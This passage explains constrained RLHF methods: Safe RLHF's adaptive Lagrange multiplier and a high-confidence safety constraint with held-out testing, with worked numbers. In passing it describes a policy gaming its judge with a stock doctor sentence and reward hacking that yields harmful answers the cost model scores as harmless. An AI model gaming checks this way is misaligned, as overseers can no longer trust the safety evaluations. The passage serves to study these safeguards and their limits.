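To do this, the program trains the policy on helpfulness − λ × cost. The number λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, acts as the weight on harm. The program updates it repeatedly:

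ln(new λ) = ln(λ) + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

Here α sets how fast λ changes. In the third round of training, the limit was −3, α was 0.04 and λ started at 1. If the average cost was then −1, which is 2 above the limit, ln λ would rise by 0.08 and λ would become 1.08, so harm would count for more in the next update. If the average cost later fell to −5, λ would drop to about 0.99 and helpfulness would count for more again.

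Dai and colleagues compared this adjusted weight with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two smallest and three largest improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the policy with the adjusted weight better overall. In principle, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should favour much the same balance. But with adjustment, nobody has to know the right value in advance, and the value can change as the policy does.

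After three rounds, human reviewers found harmful content in 2.5% of responses to the test prompts, compared with 53% for the starting model. The multiplier doesn't account for all of this drop, because each round also added new human comparisons, and later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers.

The same method could enforce a criterion in a rubric. A developer could require at least 95% of answers about fever to say when to seek urgent care. If 40% of answers failed, λ would rise until the failure rate came down to 5%, and fall if the rate dropped below that. The developer would set a target for behaviour instead of a weight whose effect is hard to predict. None of these studies tested this with a rubric. The method would fail if the policy never met the criterion, since λ would keep growing while GRPO had no successful answers to learn from. The target also applies to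 the judge's verdicts, so the policy could reach 95% by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor.

A limit on the average also lets safe responses *compensate* for harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of +6, the average is −3, so the policy meets the limit even though one response in ten is harmful. A gate applies to each response separately, so a safe answer to one parent can't make up for a dangerous answer to another.

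### Checking the target on new prompts

A policy can meet a limit during training and exceed it on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add two safeguards. During training they use a stricter constraint than the one they need, which leaves a margin for error. Afterwards they run the policy on prompts they had set aside and calculate a cautious estimate of its average cost:

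upper bound = average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the number of responses in the test, and t depends on how sure the developer wants to be. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. For example, suppose the limit is 0, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. If the developer accepts a 10% risk of error, t is about 1.28. With 400 responses, the bound is −0.5 + 0.64 = 0.14, so the policy fails. With 4,000 responses and the other values unchanged, the bound is −0.30, so the policy passes.

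The researchers ran the full procedure 30 times with a small Qwen model and a 10% limit on the risk of returning an unsafe policy, and it never returned one. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, since a method with a true failure rate of 10% would have no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time. They also compared the method with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2 3B, using five limits and one training run for each. The new method met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30, so the stricter constraint doesn't seem to have made the policy less useful.

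The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, and it assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may reword requests to avoid detection. The method also uses the same cost model for training and for the final test, so if the policy learns to write harmful answers that this model scores as harmless, those answers will pass on new prompts too. The held-out prompts protect against an unlucky sample, but detecting reward hacking requires a different judge, or people, to read the responses.
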